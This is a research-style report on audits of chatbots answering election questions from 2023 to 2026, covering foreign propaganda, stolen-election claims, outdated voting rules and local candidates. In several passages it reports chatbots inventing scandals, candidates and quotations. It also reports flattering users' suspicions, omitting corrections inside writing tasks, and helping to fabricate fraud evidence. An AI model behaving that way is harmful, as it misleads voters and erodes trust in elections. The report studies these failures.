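In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) on 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Researchers asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and gave the same 30 questions to ordinary search engines for comparison.

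According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyze it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed an answer as a complete failure if it did none of these and as muddled if it did only some.

Complete failures were less common among chatbots than among search engines, even though the comparison favored the search engines. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only when every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page passed with one relevant link that didn't, even if the reader had to find it among links to propaganda.

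AI summaries at the top of search results debunked most of the false narratives, but they did so less often than chatbots and failed completely more often than ordinary search results. Google's summaries debunked the false story most of the time. Microsoft Bing's usually failed to, although they appeared for fewer than half of the questions. A voter who types a question into a search engine may therefore get a less reliable AI answer than one who asks a chatbot.

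Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. Their rarity limits what the test shows about everyday use, but not about people who have already heard a false story. NPR described a Meta AI answer that illustrates Google's second point. The answer attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a real French magazine, which had never published it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

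The results look much better than those of March 2025, but the tests are too different to show how much chatbots improved. The newer test was only in English, had no malign prompts, and covered fewer chatbots and different narratives. In the same month, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported a NewsGuard audit of 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

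Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources available in each language. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, reached a similar conclusion in a working paper. According to NPR, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This suggests that both conditions matter, but they often occur together, so the finding as NPR describes it doesn't show how much each contributes.

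NPR's results for Claude have the same limitation. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or a lack of better sources may have caused both the citations and the failures.

### Results for election stories

Most of these figures have little to do with elections. The five narratives that NewsGuard described from its March 2025 audit were about Zelensky, Ukrainian officials and soldiers, and an American base in Greece. The audits that included election stories produced very uneven results.

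In the largest audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false or misleading claims related to the Australian federal election of 3 May 2025. ABC, the Australian broadcaster that commissioned the audit, reports that 50 of the 300 answers contained false information, 233 debunked it and 17 declined to answer. The rate of false answers, about 17%, was half that of NewsGuard's general audit two months earlier. The rate may have been lower because Australian election stories attract more reliable coverage than obscure claims about Ukraine, or because the narratives were easier to reject.

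The audit doesn't show whether any voter believed a false answer. Devon Whittle, of the advocacy group Global Shield Australia, told a parliamentary inquiry that Russia had seeded material about Australia to influence AI models, but that the material didn't seem to have had a direct effect there, AAP reported.

Chatbots did worse on a story about Moldova, which held a parliamentary election in September 2025. Six of ten repeated a false claim about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, according to The Decoder. The six were Mistral's chatbot, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. This was a single story, so it can't show how often chatbots were wrong about the election.

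In another Moldovan story, a Russian campaign falsely claimed that the BBC had reported thousands of absentee ballots cast in the names of dead people in the country's 2024 elections. NewsGuard found 50 TikTok accounts that spread the claim in June 2025, with more than 50,000 views in total, and found that ChatGPT repeated it. In NewsGuard's audit that month, 94 of the 330 answers (28%) contained false information, but the audit covered Moldova's elections along with other subjects, such as the war between Israel and Iran (NewsGuard, 2025).

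The size of a claim's audience doesn't seem to be a good guide to whether a chatbot would repeat it. The story about dead voters reached few people, whereas a different Russian operation's corruption claims about Moldova's government drew 17.7 million views on X shortly before the September vote, according to Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025).

Russian campaigns have targeted other elections, but how chatbots handled those stories is less clear. In *Russia Targets Armenia's Elections*, Sadeghi, Maitland and Lee (2025) identified 18 false claims about Armenia's government, which began to spread 14 months before the June 2026 election. Leading chatbots repeated some of them. The campaign against Germany's 2025 election started only three months before the vote. A false story that starts earlier has more time to enter training data, but journalists also have more time to check it.

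## Claims of stolen US elections: what chatbots said from 2023 to 2026

The false stories Americans tell most often about their own elections are old and famous, unlike many of the Russian stories, which were new or obscure when researchers tested them. They include the claims that Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election from Donald Trump, that voting machines switch votes, that noncitizens vote in large numbers, and that mail ballots allow enough fraud to change results. By 2026 the leading chatbots almost always rejected these claims, which they would not have done if they simply repeated whatever the web repeats most. They still made many mistakes about ordinary voting rules.

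### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, when asked about fraud in the 2020 race, said the election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud", according to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023). Alexa cited Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives.

The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* attributes the answer to Alexa's access to the wrong sources, so a language model probably wasn't to blame. Amazon called the answer a bug and said it had quickly fixed it. A data void can't explain the answer either, since reliable pages about the 2020 election were easy to find, and an assistant that picks its sources badly can repeat a claim that thousands of other pages refute.

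In January 2024, the news site Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study organized a test of chatbot answers about elections. More than 40 election officials and AI experts tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral with 26 questions that voters might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

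One of the questions was whether there was voter fraud in Georgia. Claude replied that it had no definitive evidence either way, called fraud claims "complex political issues" and added that "reasonable people can disagree in good faith". The raters considered this extremely harmful, because several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's 2020 victory in the state. A good answer would have mentioned those reviews, although the question didn't specify 2020 and a flat "no" would also have been wrong, since isolated cases of fraud do occur. Mixtral correctly wrote that there was no evidence of widespread fraud, but supported this with quotations from Georgia's secretary of state that the model had probably made up.

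All the raters found all five models accurate on only one question, from a user who worried that the 2020 election had been stolen and wanted evidence to show people who disagreed. The models got about half the answers wrong across the whole test but did best on this, the most famous false story. Proof News suggested that the companies might have added safeguards for that subject.

In August 2024 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, noted that some chatbots had refused to say who won the 2020 election. A refusal can leave voters thinking the result is still in doubt, even though it doesn't repeat the false claim that the election was stolen.

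Proof News tried newer rumors on 4 and 5 November 2024, the day before the presidential election and election day itself. It took five debunked claims from NewsGuard, such as that Haitian migrants were voting illegally in two Georgia counties and that Kentucky's machines wouldn't let people select Trump. It put them to five products, with these results according to Proof News' *What’s Up With ChatGPT?*:

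| Product | Claims clearly debunked | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5 of 5 | None |
| Copilot | 4 of 5 | Refused one |
| Meta AI | 4 of 5 | Partly disputed one |
| ChatGPT (free version) | 0 of 5 | Did not identify any claim as false |
| Google's AI Overview | 0 of 5 | Gave no answers |

ChatGPT said officials would need to investigate the claim about Haitian migrants thoroughly. Copilot correctly reported that Russian actors had made the video behind the claim.

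According to Proof News, Copilot and Perplexity were built on ChatGPT, so differences in pretraining probably don't explain the gap. Some of the rumors were only weeks old, and a product that searched the web could find articles debunking them, whereas ChatGPT may have answered without searching. Copilot may also have had an advantage because Microsoft already worked with NewsGuard, which had supplied the claims. Each product was tested on only five claims, so the results are better evidence that products built on related models can behave differently than of how often each product fails.

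### How answers shifted during the 2024 campaign

Both Proof News tests captured answers at a single point in time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024, with most questions asked every day. It used 573 questions, each in 22 versions, some of which added a detail about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". Only six questions were about election integrity, and none of the study's four analyses scores answers about stolen elections, so its results are more useful for judging how much to trust a single audit.

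The team converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far it was from the model's average answer to the same question. Answers from models without web access changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October change coincided with a switch to a new version of GPT-4o, but the team found no clear reason for the other two. The 3 September change affected several Claude and GPT models. It would be odd for rival companies' models to change on the same day, so the cause might be in the study's own software.

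The changes were usually small. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written that Kamala Harris wasn't the nominee, but after 3 September it typically wrote that her nomination was unconfirmed. This was still out of date, because the Democrats had nominated her a month earlier.

GPT-4o's answers changed more when the user claimed to be a Republican or a Democrat than when the user gave other personal details. In Cen and colleagues' example from a Claude model, the user's stated party mainly affected emphasis and the order of points. They queried models through developer interfaces and cut answers off after 128 tokens, so the results may not match what people saw in chatbots. Still, auditors who ask each question once, with no information about the user, could miss such differences.

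### ISD's test before the 2026 midterms

In June 2026, ISD tested six models on US elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). The team wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen asked about ordinary matters such as registration and voter ID. The other five, such as "Why is Michigan against cleaning its voter rolls?", were designed to lead the model toward a false or misleading claim. The team asked each model every question in English and Spanish, with web search available, and collected 2,400 answers.

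The models refuted the misleading claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed the claims in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. No model affirmed them in more than two of its 50 answers in either language (4%).

The models were much less reliable on ordinary questions. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. About 16% had the right basic answer but left out something a voter might need, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The models that did well on ordinary questions were not always the ones that rejected misleading claims most firmly:

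| Model | Ordinary questions answered accurately and completely | Misleading claims met with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 4% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 22% |

Both columns are for English. Gemini and Muse Spark together gave about 20 of the roughly 27 English answers that failed to refute a claim. Grok refuted every claim but fully answered only two-thirds of the ordinary questions. Refuting a fraud claim and answering questions about a state's rules therefore seem to depend on different things.

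Hedging wasn't always a mistake. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. But one of the questions about the state referred to illegal harvesting in the 2018 race in its 9th District, which did happen, and officials threw out the result. Another was how many other elections harvesters might have influenced without anyone knowing, and an honest answer has to include some uncertainty.

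The low rate of affirmed claims, 11 of 600 answers, is also less precise than it looks. A language model scored the answers to the misleading questions, and analysts checked about 30 of them (5%) by hand, judging the scoring 92% to 100% accurate. A sample that small would probably include at most one affirmed claim, so the check can't confirm the rate. Given the check, though, the model is unlikely to have missed a large number of affirmed claims.

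### Outdated rules and the gap in Spanish

Outdated rules caused some of the most widespread errors on ordinary questions. When asked whether Pennsylvania notifies voters of mistakes on mail ballots, every model wrote in at least one language that officials could reject a ballot just because its envelope date was missing or wrong, which a court had ruled against in 2025. For Arizona, five of the six models gave an old deadline for fixing a mismatched signature. DeepSeek used 2024 election dates in 15 answers, and Muse Spark twice put the 2026 election on 4 November, a day late.

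Repetition may matter more for these errors than for the fraud stories, because pages with Pennsylvania's old rule could easily outnumber pages about the ruling. De la Fuente and colleagues didn't count the pages, but they advise election officials to look for old material still on their websites.

The models gave accurate and complete answers to 55% of ordinary questions in Spanish, compared with 71% in English. Missing details accounted for about 64% of the drop. For example, when asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models answered fully 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Across all ordinary questions, GPT-5.5 fell only to 82% in Spanish, while Muse Spark fell to 38%.

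The gap nearly disappeared for misleading claims, although Spanish answers to them directed users to official sources less often (69% compared with 81%). The gap may have narrowed because rejecting a familiar accusation takes less local information than explaining how to vote by mail. Answers to misleading claims also faced a different standard, since they could count as refutations without listing every exception to a rule.

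The team chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the 29% isn't an estimate for the whole country. They asked each question only once. They tested five models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the companies' own apps, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They warn that the good results on misleading claims may not extend to new or very local rumors, and that longer conversations could produce worse answers.

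### What happened when users pushed back

The Brennan Center tested longer conversations for its August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that between February and August, the center's researchers gave six chatbots false claims based on the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results. The researchers posed as users sympathetic to the claims and kept questioning the answers.

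Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to flatter and agree with users. But every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even after repeated challenges, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The chatbots often praised users for their patriotism or sympathized with their suspicions before presenting the facts.

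A third of the responses had a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, so roughly one in six must have had both. When asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea but wrote that workers count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious user who spots such an error may trust the rest of the answer less.

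Many of the broken links pointed to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, some of which the Trump administration had removed. Norden told Hendrix that he didn't know what chatbots would do if agencies they used to rely on began publishing bad information.

The chatbots did much worse with pictures. Most failed to identify AI-generated images of election fraud, including images they had made themselves, and some connected the images to real events. A user may therefore get a sound answer about how common ballot fraud is but still be told that a fake photograph of it is real.

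### Why chatbots reject the most repeated stories

Since 2020, courts, election officials and journalists have published many refutations of the fraud stories, and the web text used to train models probably includes many of them. This would fit the small experiments in which the balance of true and false statements affected which version a model preferred. De la Fuente and colleagues favor a similar explanation. They found that models did better on specific claims about past elections than on vaguer worries about ballot harvesting or noncitizen voting, which journalists find harder to debunk.

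Models can still repeat a false story after it has been debunked. GPT-3 blamed the US government for 9/11 even though people had been refuting that story for years. In September 2024, Mendelson reported in *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* that leading models gave misleading information 30% of the time when asked about Harris and Trump, although much of the false material about Harris was old and thoroughly debunked. The 30% covers all the questions, so it isn't the rate at which models repeated debunked rumors.

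Companies may also have used post-training to prepare models for well-known election claims. In the January 2024 test, all five models answered accurately about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. They probably did so without searching the web, since the comparable models that Cen and colleagues used that July still had no built-in search. Either post-training or debunking in the pretraining text could explain the accurate answers.

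Differences between companies are better evidence of post-training's effect. Grok and Gemini presumably learned from much of the same public web text, yet Gemini hedged on 18% of ISD's misleading claims and Grok refuted them all. Differences in how the products search could also contribute. But post-training doesn't always help. Claude's 2024 remark about reasonable people disagreeing reads more like a trained habit of neutrality than a claim picked up from a web page about Georgia.

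Search results are another likely influence. In ISD's test, news media supplied 40% of the citations in answers to misleading claims, and a search for a famous fraud story will usually find articles that debunk it. This could also explain why Copilot and Perplexity handled recent rumors well in November 2024.

But search can't be necessary in every case. About 50 of the 300 Spanish answers to ISD's misleading claims (one in six) had no links, and only about 33 failed to refute the claim, so at least 17 must have refuted one without citing anything. Some of those models may have searched without linking to what they found, but the January 2024 result makes it plausible that training alone was sometimes enough.

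None of these audits separates the three explanations. Researchers could do so by asking about the same claims with and without post-training, and with and without search. If only one explanation were true, the results should look like this:

| Main cause | Base model, no search | Chatbot, search off | Chatbot, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking in pretraining text | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
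| Post-training | Repeats | Rejects | Rejects |
| Search results | Repeats | Repeats or hedges | Rejects |

The researchers would need to prompt the base version of an open model, such as Olmo 3, in several styles. To test the debunking explanation more directly, they could remove the refutations from the pretraining text and train the model again.

Audits of chatbots should also include new rumors. Norden expects false stories about the 2026 election to reuse old themes, so he hopes chatbots that reject those themes will handle new versions. This may work for a story about burned ballots in Marlow County, which resembles many earlier accusations. But a chatbot that rejects stories by theme might also reject a true one, such as a report of election fraud in North Carolina in 2018. An audit made up only of false claims would count rejecting stories by theme as a success, so audits should include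 some real cases of fraud.

The 2026 results rule out the simplest version of the repetition argument, in which chatbots repeat false stories in proportion to how often those stories appear on the web. Frequency could still have an effect, because the audits mostly used famous stories, which are probably also refuted the most.

### False claims inside routine tasks

People also ask chatbots to write things, and these requests can include false claims. For example, someone might ask for a 100-word newsletter item about Marlow County burning 2,000 mail ballots. Because the user hasn't asked whether the story is true, a chatbot might simply write the item.

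*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this problem with 300 false premises on many subjects. One was a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity, although he didn't win the prize for relativity. Each model received every premise first by itself and then with a description of the user's task, instructions about the output, and a line discouraging unrequested comments. Another language model judged whether each answer corrected the error.

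| Model | Corrected the premise by itself | Still corrected it within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 51% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 10% |

Within a task, models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the premises they corrected when these were presented alone. These rates probably overstate the risk of a single request, because the team tried up to ten versions of each task and seems to have counted a failure if any version produced one. The median number of attempts before a failure was between one and four, depending on the model. Because of the line discouraging comments, a model that left out a correction was also partly doing what the user had asked. The study doesn't show how often models would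 leave out corrections without that line.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still recognize the error but don't act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal activity at the false words was almost identical in the two conditions, as was a measure of how unexpected those words were to the model. This is limited evidence, because the same words would probably produce similar activity even if the model had not detected the error. A comparison with true premises would help show whether it had. The models' behavior is more convincing evidence, since a model that corrects a claim in one setting must have the information it needs to do so.

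An instruction to check facts raised Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate from 0% to 20.5% on 134 premises it had previously failed to correct, but it didn't help Llama. Directly changing Qwen's internal activity raised the rate to 58.2% but lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test from 78% to 61%, so this version would be hard to use in a product.

ISD's results show a similar pattern for a true but easily missed rule. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked directly about the number, models mentioned this alternative in 10 of 12 answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about mail voting, they mentioned the number only nine times and the alternative only four times. A model can evidently have access to a fact and still omit it when the question doesn't ask about it directly.

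None of this proves that chatbots would write a newsletter item about a stolen 2020 election. Only 39 of Chen and colleagues' premises were tagged as political, and the team deliberately chose errors that weren't obvious. Models may recognize famous fraud claims even when they are embedded in a task. In the Brennan Center's tests, all the chatbots offered advice on making convincing fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused to write 100 prompts for generating it, but Grok wrote them. Those requests were openly deceptive, so they don't show how chatbots respond when someone who believes a rumor asks for help with a newsletter.

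The gap between answering questions and doing tasks could matter in practice. Nearly half of the users in Waight and colleagues' sample of political conversations wanted a piece of writing, and the bushfire models made the false arrest claim most often in briefings, sometimes without its false number. Election auditors could measure this gap by presenting each false claim to a chatbot twice, once as a question and once in an ordinary writing request that doesn't tell it to avoid comments.

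## Voting rules and local candidates: errors where little has been written

Chatbots do worse on election subjects that few web pages cover. Thousands of pages refute the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election, but only a few may give one county's current registration deadline or list the candidates for one seat. In ISD's test, de la Fuente and colleagues found that 29% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Most such errors probably have little to do with propaganda. Some are facts that used to be true, and others have no obvious source.

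### Grok and the 2024 ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden left the race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, that wrongly listed nine states as having passed their ballot deadlines. If Grok had been right, Democrats couldn't have put Kamala Harris on the ballot in states such as Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas.

The deadline hadn't passed in any of the nine states. The Brennan Center explained that Democrats hadn't formally nominated Biden yet, so states could list Harris once the party nominated her. Pennsylvania had until 27 August to send its counties the candidates' names, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

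Posts with Grok's answer spread quickly on social media and reached millions of people. Lead Stories' *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee* (2024) describes an Instagram user who copied Grok's list on the day Biden withdrew and added that over 130 electoral votes were "in the toilet". Unlike Pravda stories, which travel from web pages to chatbots, this claim went from a chatbot to the web, where a crawler could save it for a later model's training data.

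It is unclear where Grok got the claim. Five secretaries of state described the false information as "produced by Grok" in a letter to Musk on 5 August (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). The chatbot may have made it up or found people speculating online that day.

Reliable pages on the question were probably scarce in the first hours, so a data void could explain Grok's first wrong answers. But Grok kept giving them until 31 July, which a data void can't explain because fact-checkers had published the right answer by then.

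The secretaries asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site that the National Association of Secretaries of State runs. Some other companies already did this. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024) reports that X instead added a notice before Grok's election answers. The notice points users to Vote.gov, a federal site, according to The Decoder's *State officials demand urgent changes to X's Grok AI chatbot* (2024). Such a notice might not have done much about the July posts, since anyone who copies an answer can leave the notice out.

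### The Scottish and Welsh elections of May 2026

Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments on 7 May 2026. On 27 March, the think tank Demos put 75 questions about three Scottish constituencies to each of five AI services, according to Robinson's *A Scottish Post*. Of the answers, 55.6% were entirely accurate, 25.3% were partly accurate and 8.75% were entirely inaccurate. The last two groups make up the 34.1% that Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* quotes from the Demos report, *Electoral Hallucinations*. The other 10% or so presumably includes refusals.

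| Service | Answers with factual errors |
|---|---|
| Replika | 56.4% |
| ChatGPT | 46.2% |
| Google AI Overviews | about 37% |
| Gemini | 21.8% |
| Grok | 9.0% |

Robinson gives no figure for AI Overviews. The figure in the table is derived from the overall rate, assuming every service gave the same number of answers. Few voters would choose Replika, a companion chatbot, for research, and without it the overall error rate would be about 28.5%.

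Lepper (2026) reports in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* that ChatGPT got the date of the election wrong by more than two months and Gemini misstated a candidate's position on a bill about assisted dying. Replika invented an accusation of nepotism against a candidate. The researchers also found chatbots inventing a candidate and an expenses scandal. According to Robinson, the chatbots invented scandals when asked what scandals surrounded a candidate. That wording makes a chatbot more likely to name one, even if none exists.

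Some answers wrongly told voters to bring ID to Scottish Parliament elections, though it is required only at polling stations for elections such as UK general elections. There are probably many more pages about the UK-wide rule, so this error may resemble the one involving US vaccine ages in Waight and colleagues' study.

In Wales, BBC journalists posed as fictional voters and asked chatbots whom to vote for, who was standing and how the voting system worked. CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026) names ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Robinson's list adds Meta AI.

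All of the chatbots described the new voting system accurately, but they did worse on individual constituencies. Some placed a town in the wrong constituency, more than one listed people who weren't standing there, and even the better lists left candidates out. Gemini named a member of the Welsh parliament who had died in 2025.

If scarce coverage causes errors, we would expect this contrast, because many outlets explain a national reform and few list the candidates in one constituency. But Claude also wrote that Rhun ap Iorwerth had led Plaid Cymru "until recently", although he was still its leader. Journalists often write about party leaders, so scarce coverage is a poor explanation for that error.

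OpenAI responded that ChatGPT gave accurate information but could make mistakes, and that the company was working on factual accuracy. Google said it had designed Gemini to present several points of view and advised people to check its answers.

### Invented biographies of John Swinney

Some false material about Scottish politicians existed outside the chatbots. Villegas (2025) reports in *Amazon takes down AI-generated biographies of SNP politicians* that Amazon removed several apparently AI-generated biographies in July 2025. One, *John Swinney: Scotland's Education Architect*, claimed that Scotland's first minister was born in Ohio to a Polish mother named Kazimiera and became a teacher. Swinney comes from Edinburgh, his mother was named Agnes, and he has never taught, although he was once responsible for education policy.

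A book about Nicola Sturgeon, a former first minister, described her "mom" as a "nearby press flesher", apparently a garbled version of "local politician". Such strange substitutions suggest that someone ran an existing text through rewriting software.

Neither Villegas nor Robinson reports that a chatbot repeated anything from the books. Crawlers may never have saved the full text, and reliable accounts of Swinney's life are easy to find. The books could still mislead voters directly. Villegas notes that fake quotations attributed to a biography of Mark Carney went viral during Canada's 2025 election.

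The name Kazimiera could help trace the book's influence. If a chatbot gave it as the name of Swinney's mother, the answer would almost certainly have come from the book or from someone quoting it. The expenses and nepotism stories in the Demos test contain no similar detail that would identify their source.

### Candidates with few pages

An accurate page can also change a chatbot's answers when little else has been written on the subject. Dustin Lloyd, who ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had only basic information about him. He published a Q&A about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history with his policy goals, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

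This is one candidate's experience, and other things could have changed in the meantime. But it fits Guerra and colleagues' experiment, in which a single planted page often supplied the answer on a subject with no other coverage. An opponent could presumably do the same with a false page.

Chatbots can also repeat false stories about well-known people. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, and describes the video as linked to Russia. Many reliable pages covered Talarico, but there would have been few pages about the new accusation at first.

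### Accuracy and completeness in US tests

The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice before the 2026 midterms. In the first round, in September and October 2025, it covered six states and asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. In the second, in January and February 2026, it covered three of those states and added questions about mail voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting. States United (2026) describes the total as nearly 1,000 answers, although the two rounds add up to 899.

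States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers (about 15) and 8.2% of ChatGPT's (about 23) in a first round of questions. A second round found no errors in 402 answers. The change is encouraging, but the two rounds used different questions, and many of Google's second-round answers were only lists of links, with no statements to check.

Accurate answers were often incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for an office, the written answers often left out declared candidates:

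| Office | ChatGPT lists with candidates missing | Google AI lists with candidates missing |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Attorney general | 35.7% | 42.9% |
| Secretary of state | 28.6% | 42.9% |

These percentages come from few answers. The percentages for governor are consistent with a total of 18 lists from ChatGPT and nine from Google. Every list for governor of Arizona was incomplete, compared with 44.4% of those for Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more people were still filing, so the chatbots had more names to find and more recent changes to keep up with.

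States United considers this a structural limitation, because AI systems that search only periodically will lag behind the official list. The chatbots' choice of sources may matter as much. ChatGPT averaged more than five Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor, but in almost every test condition, no answer about candidates linked directly to a state election site. Even when reliable information is scarce on the web, it may be available on an official page that the chatbot doesn't use.

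ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of answers to the other questions. Without the voter's address, it could do little except refer the voter to the state's lookup tool. For the other questions, it had enough material to write a plausible answer.

The absence of factual errors doesn't contradict ISD's 29% as sharply as it seems to, because ISD counted incomplete answers too.

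Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI answers about news, reported a much higher failure rate in May 2026. It said that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The company had put more than 3,100 questions on several news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

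An answer failed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean, or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. About 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only for bias or sources. A correct answer with one link to a Russian state broadcaster would fail, even if the link had no effect on the text. The 90% failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how often voters get false information.

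Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it built with advice from experts. The newsletter anchorchange, written by one of those experts, instead describes more than 12,500 "expert-judged responses". If the AI model did most of the grading, the results depend on how well its decisions match the experts'. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies didn't comment.

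Grok had the highest rate of factual errors about elections in Forum AI's test, at nearly 52%, but the lowest in the Demos test. The two tests covered different countries, questions and dates, so a voter can't safely infer from either that Grok is generally better or worse than its rivals.

### How repetition preserves an old rule

Pages about the last election stay online, and pages about the next one accumulate slowly, so a model's training data may contain the last election's deadline many more times than the current one.

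Suppose that Marlow County's state let people register until 10 days before an election in 2022 and 2024, then moved the deadline to 20 days before for 2026. The page counts here are invented:

| Election the page was written for | Deadline on the page | Pages in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 days before | 300 |
| 2024 | 10 days before | 450 |
| 2026 | 20 days before | 50 |

Only 50 of the 800 pages give the current deadline. If a model learned these proportions exactly, it would give the right answer about 6% of the time when a voter didn't mention a year. A voter who relied on a wrong answer could try to register 15 days before the election and find that registration had closed.

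Mentioning the year in the question could help a great deal. Suppose "2026" appears on all 50 new pages and on 10 old ones that listed future elections. Then 50 of the 60 pages that match the question give the correct deadline, and the probability of a correct answer rises to 83%. Publishing more pages would help less. If officials and journalists wrote five times as many pages about the new rule, 250 of 1,000 pages would be correct, and the voter who left out the year would still get the old deadline 75% of the time.

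Unlike famous fraud stories, outdated voting rules seldom attract explicit refutations. When a deadline changes, most writers just give the new one, so the training data may contain hardly any statements that the old one no longer applies.

Correcting a county's website doesn't remove the old version from the training data, because a web archive keeps the copies its crawler saved earlier. If a state changes a deadline after a model's training data ends, the model can give the right one only by searching or by luck.

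In a test that Proof News helped organize in January 2024, four of the five chatbots wrongly answered that Nevada voters couldn't register in the last weeks before an election, PBS reported. Nevada had allowed people to register on election day since 2019. Pages from before 2019 could have caused this error. So could pages about other states, many of which close registration weeks in advance. A model with little text about Nevada might repeat the more common rule.

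The two explanations predict different wrong answers in the Marlow example. An answer of "10 days" would match the state's old rule, whereas "30 days" would more likely come from somewhere else. Auditors could record which rule a wrong answer matches, but they would also need to count the pages that state each rule to show that repetition caused the error.

### Stale, made up or taken from a false source

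Most of these tests report how many answers were wrong without separating the causes. The individual examples allow a rough classification:

| Error | Probable kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini named a dead politician as a candidate in Wales | Stale | Earlier pages would describe the person as a serving member |
| A chatbot described an investigation of people in the Scottish National Party as ongoing after officials had cleared them | Stale | The investigation was real |
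| DeepSeek gave 2024 election dates in ISD's test | Stale | The dates had been correct two years earlier |
| Chatbots invented a candidate and two scandals in Scotland | Made up | Demos describes them as inventions |
| Google's and Microsoft's tools accused Talarico of misconduct | False source | The claims match the fake video |
| Chatbots told Scottish voters to bring ID | Possibly another election's rule | The rule applies to UK general elections |
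| Chatbots denied that Nevada has late registration | Stale or another state's rule | Both would produce the same answer |
| Grok announced that ballot deadlines had passed | Unclear | Grok could have invented the claim or found it online |
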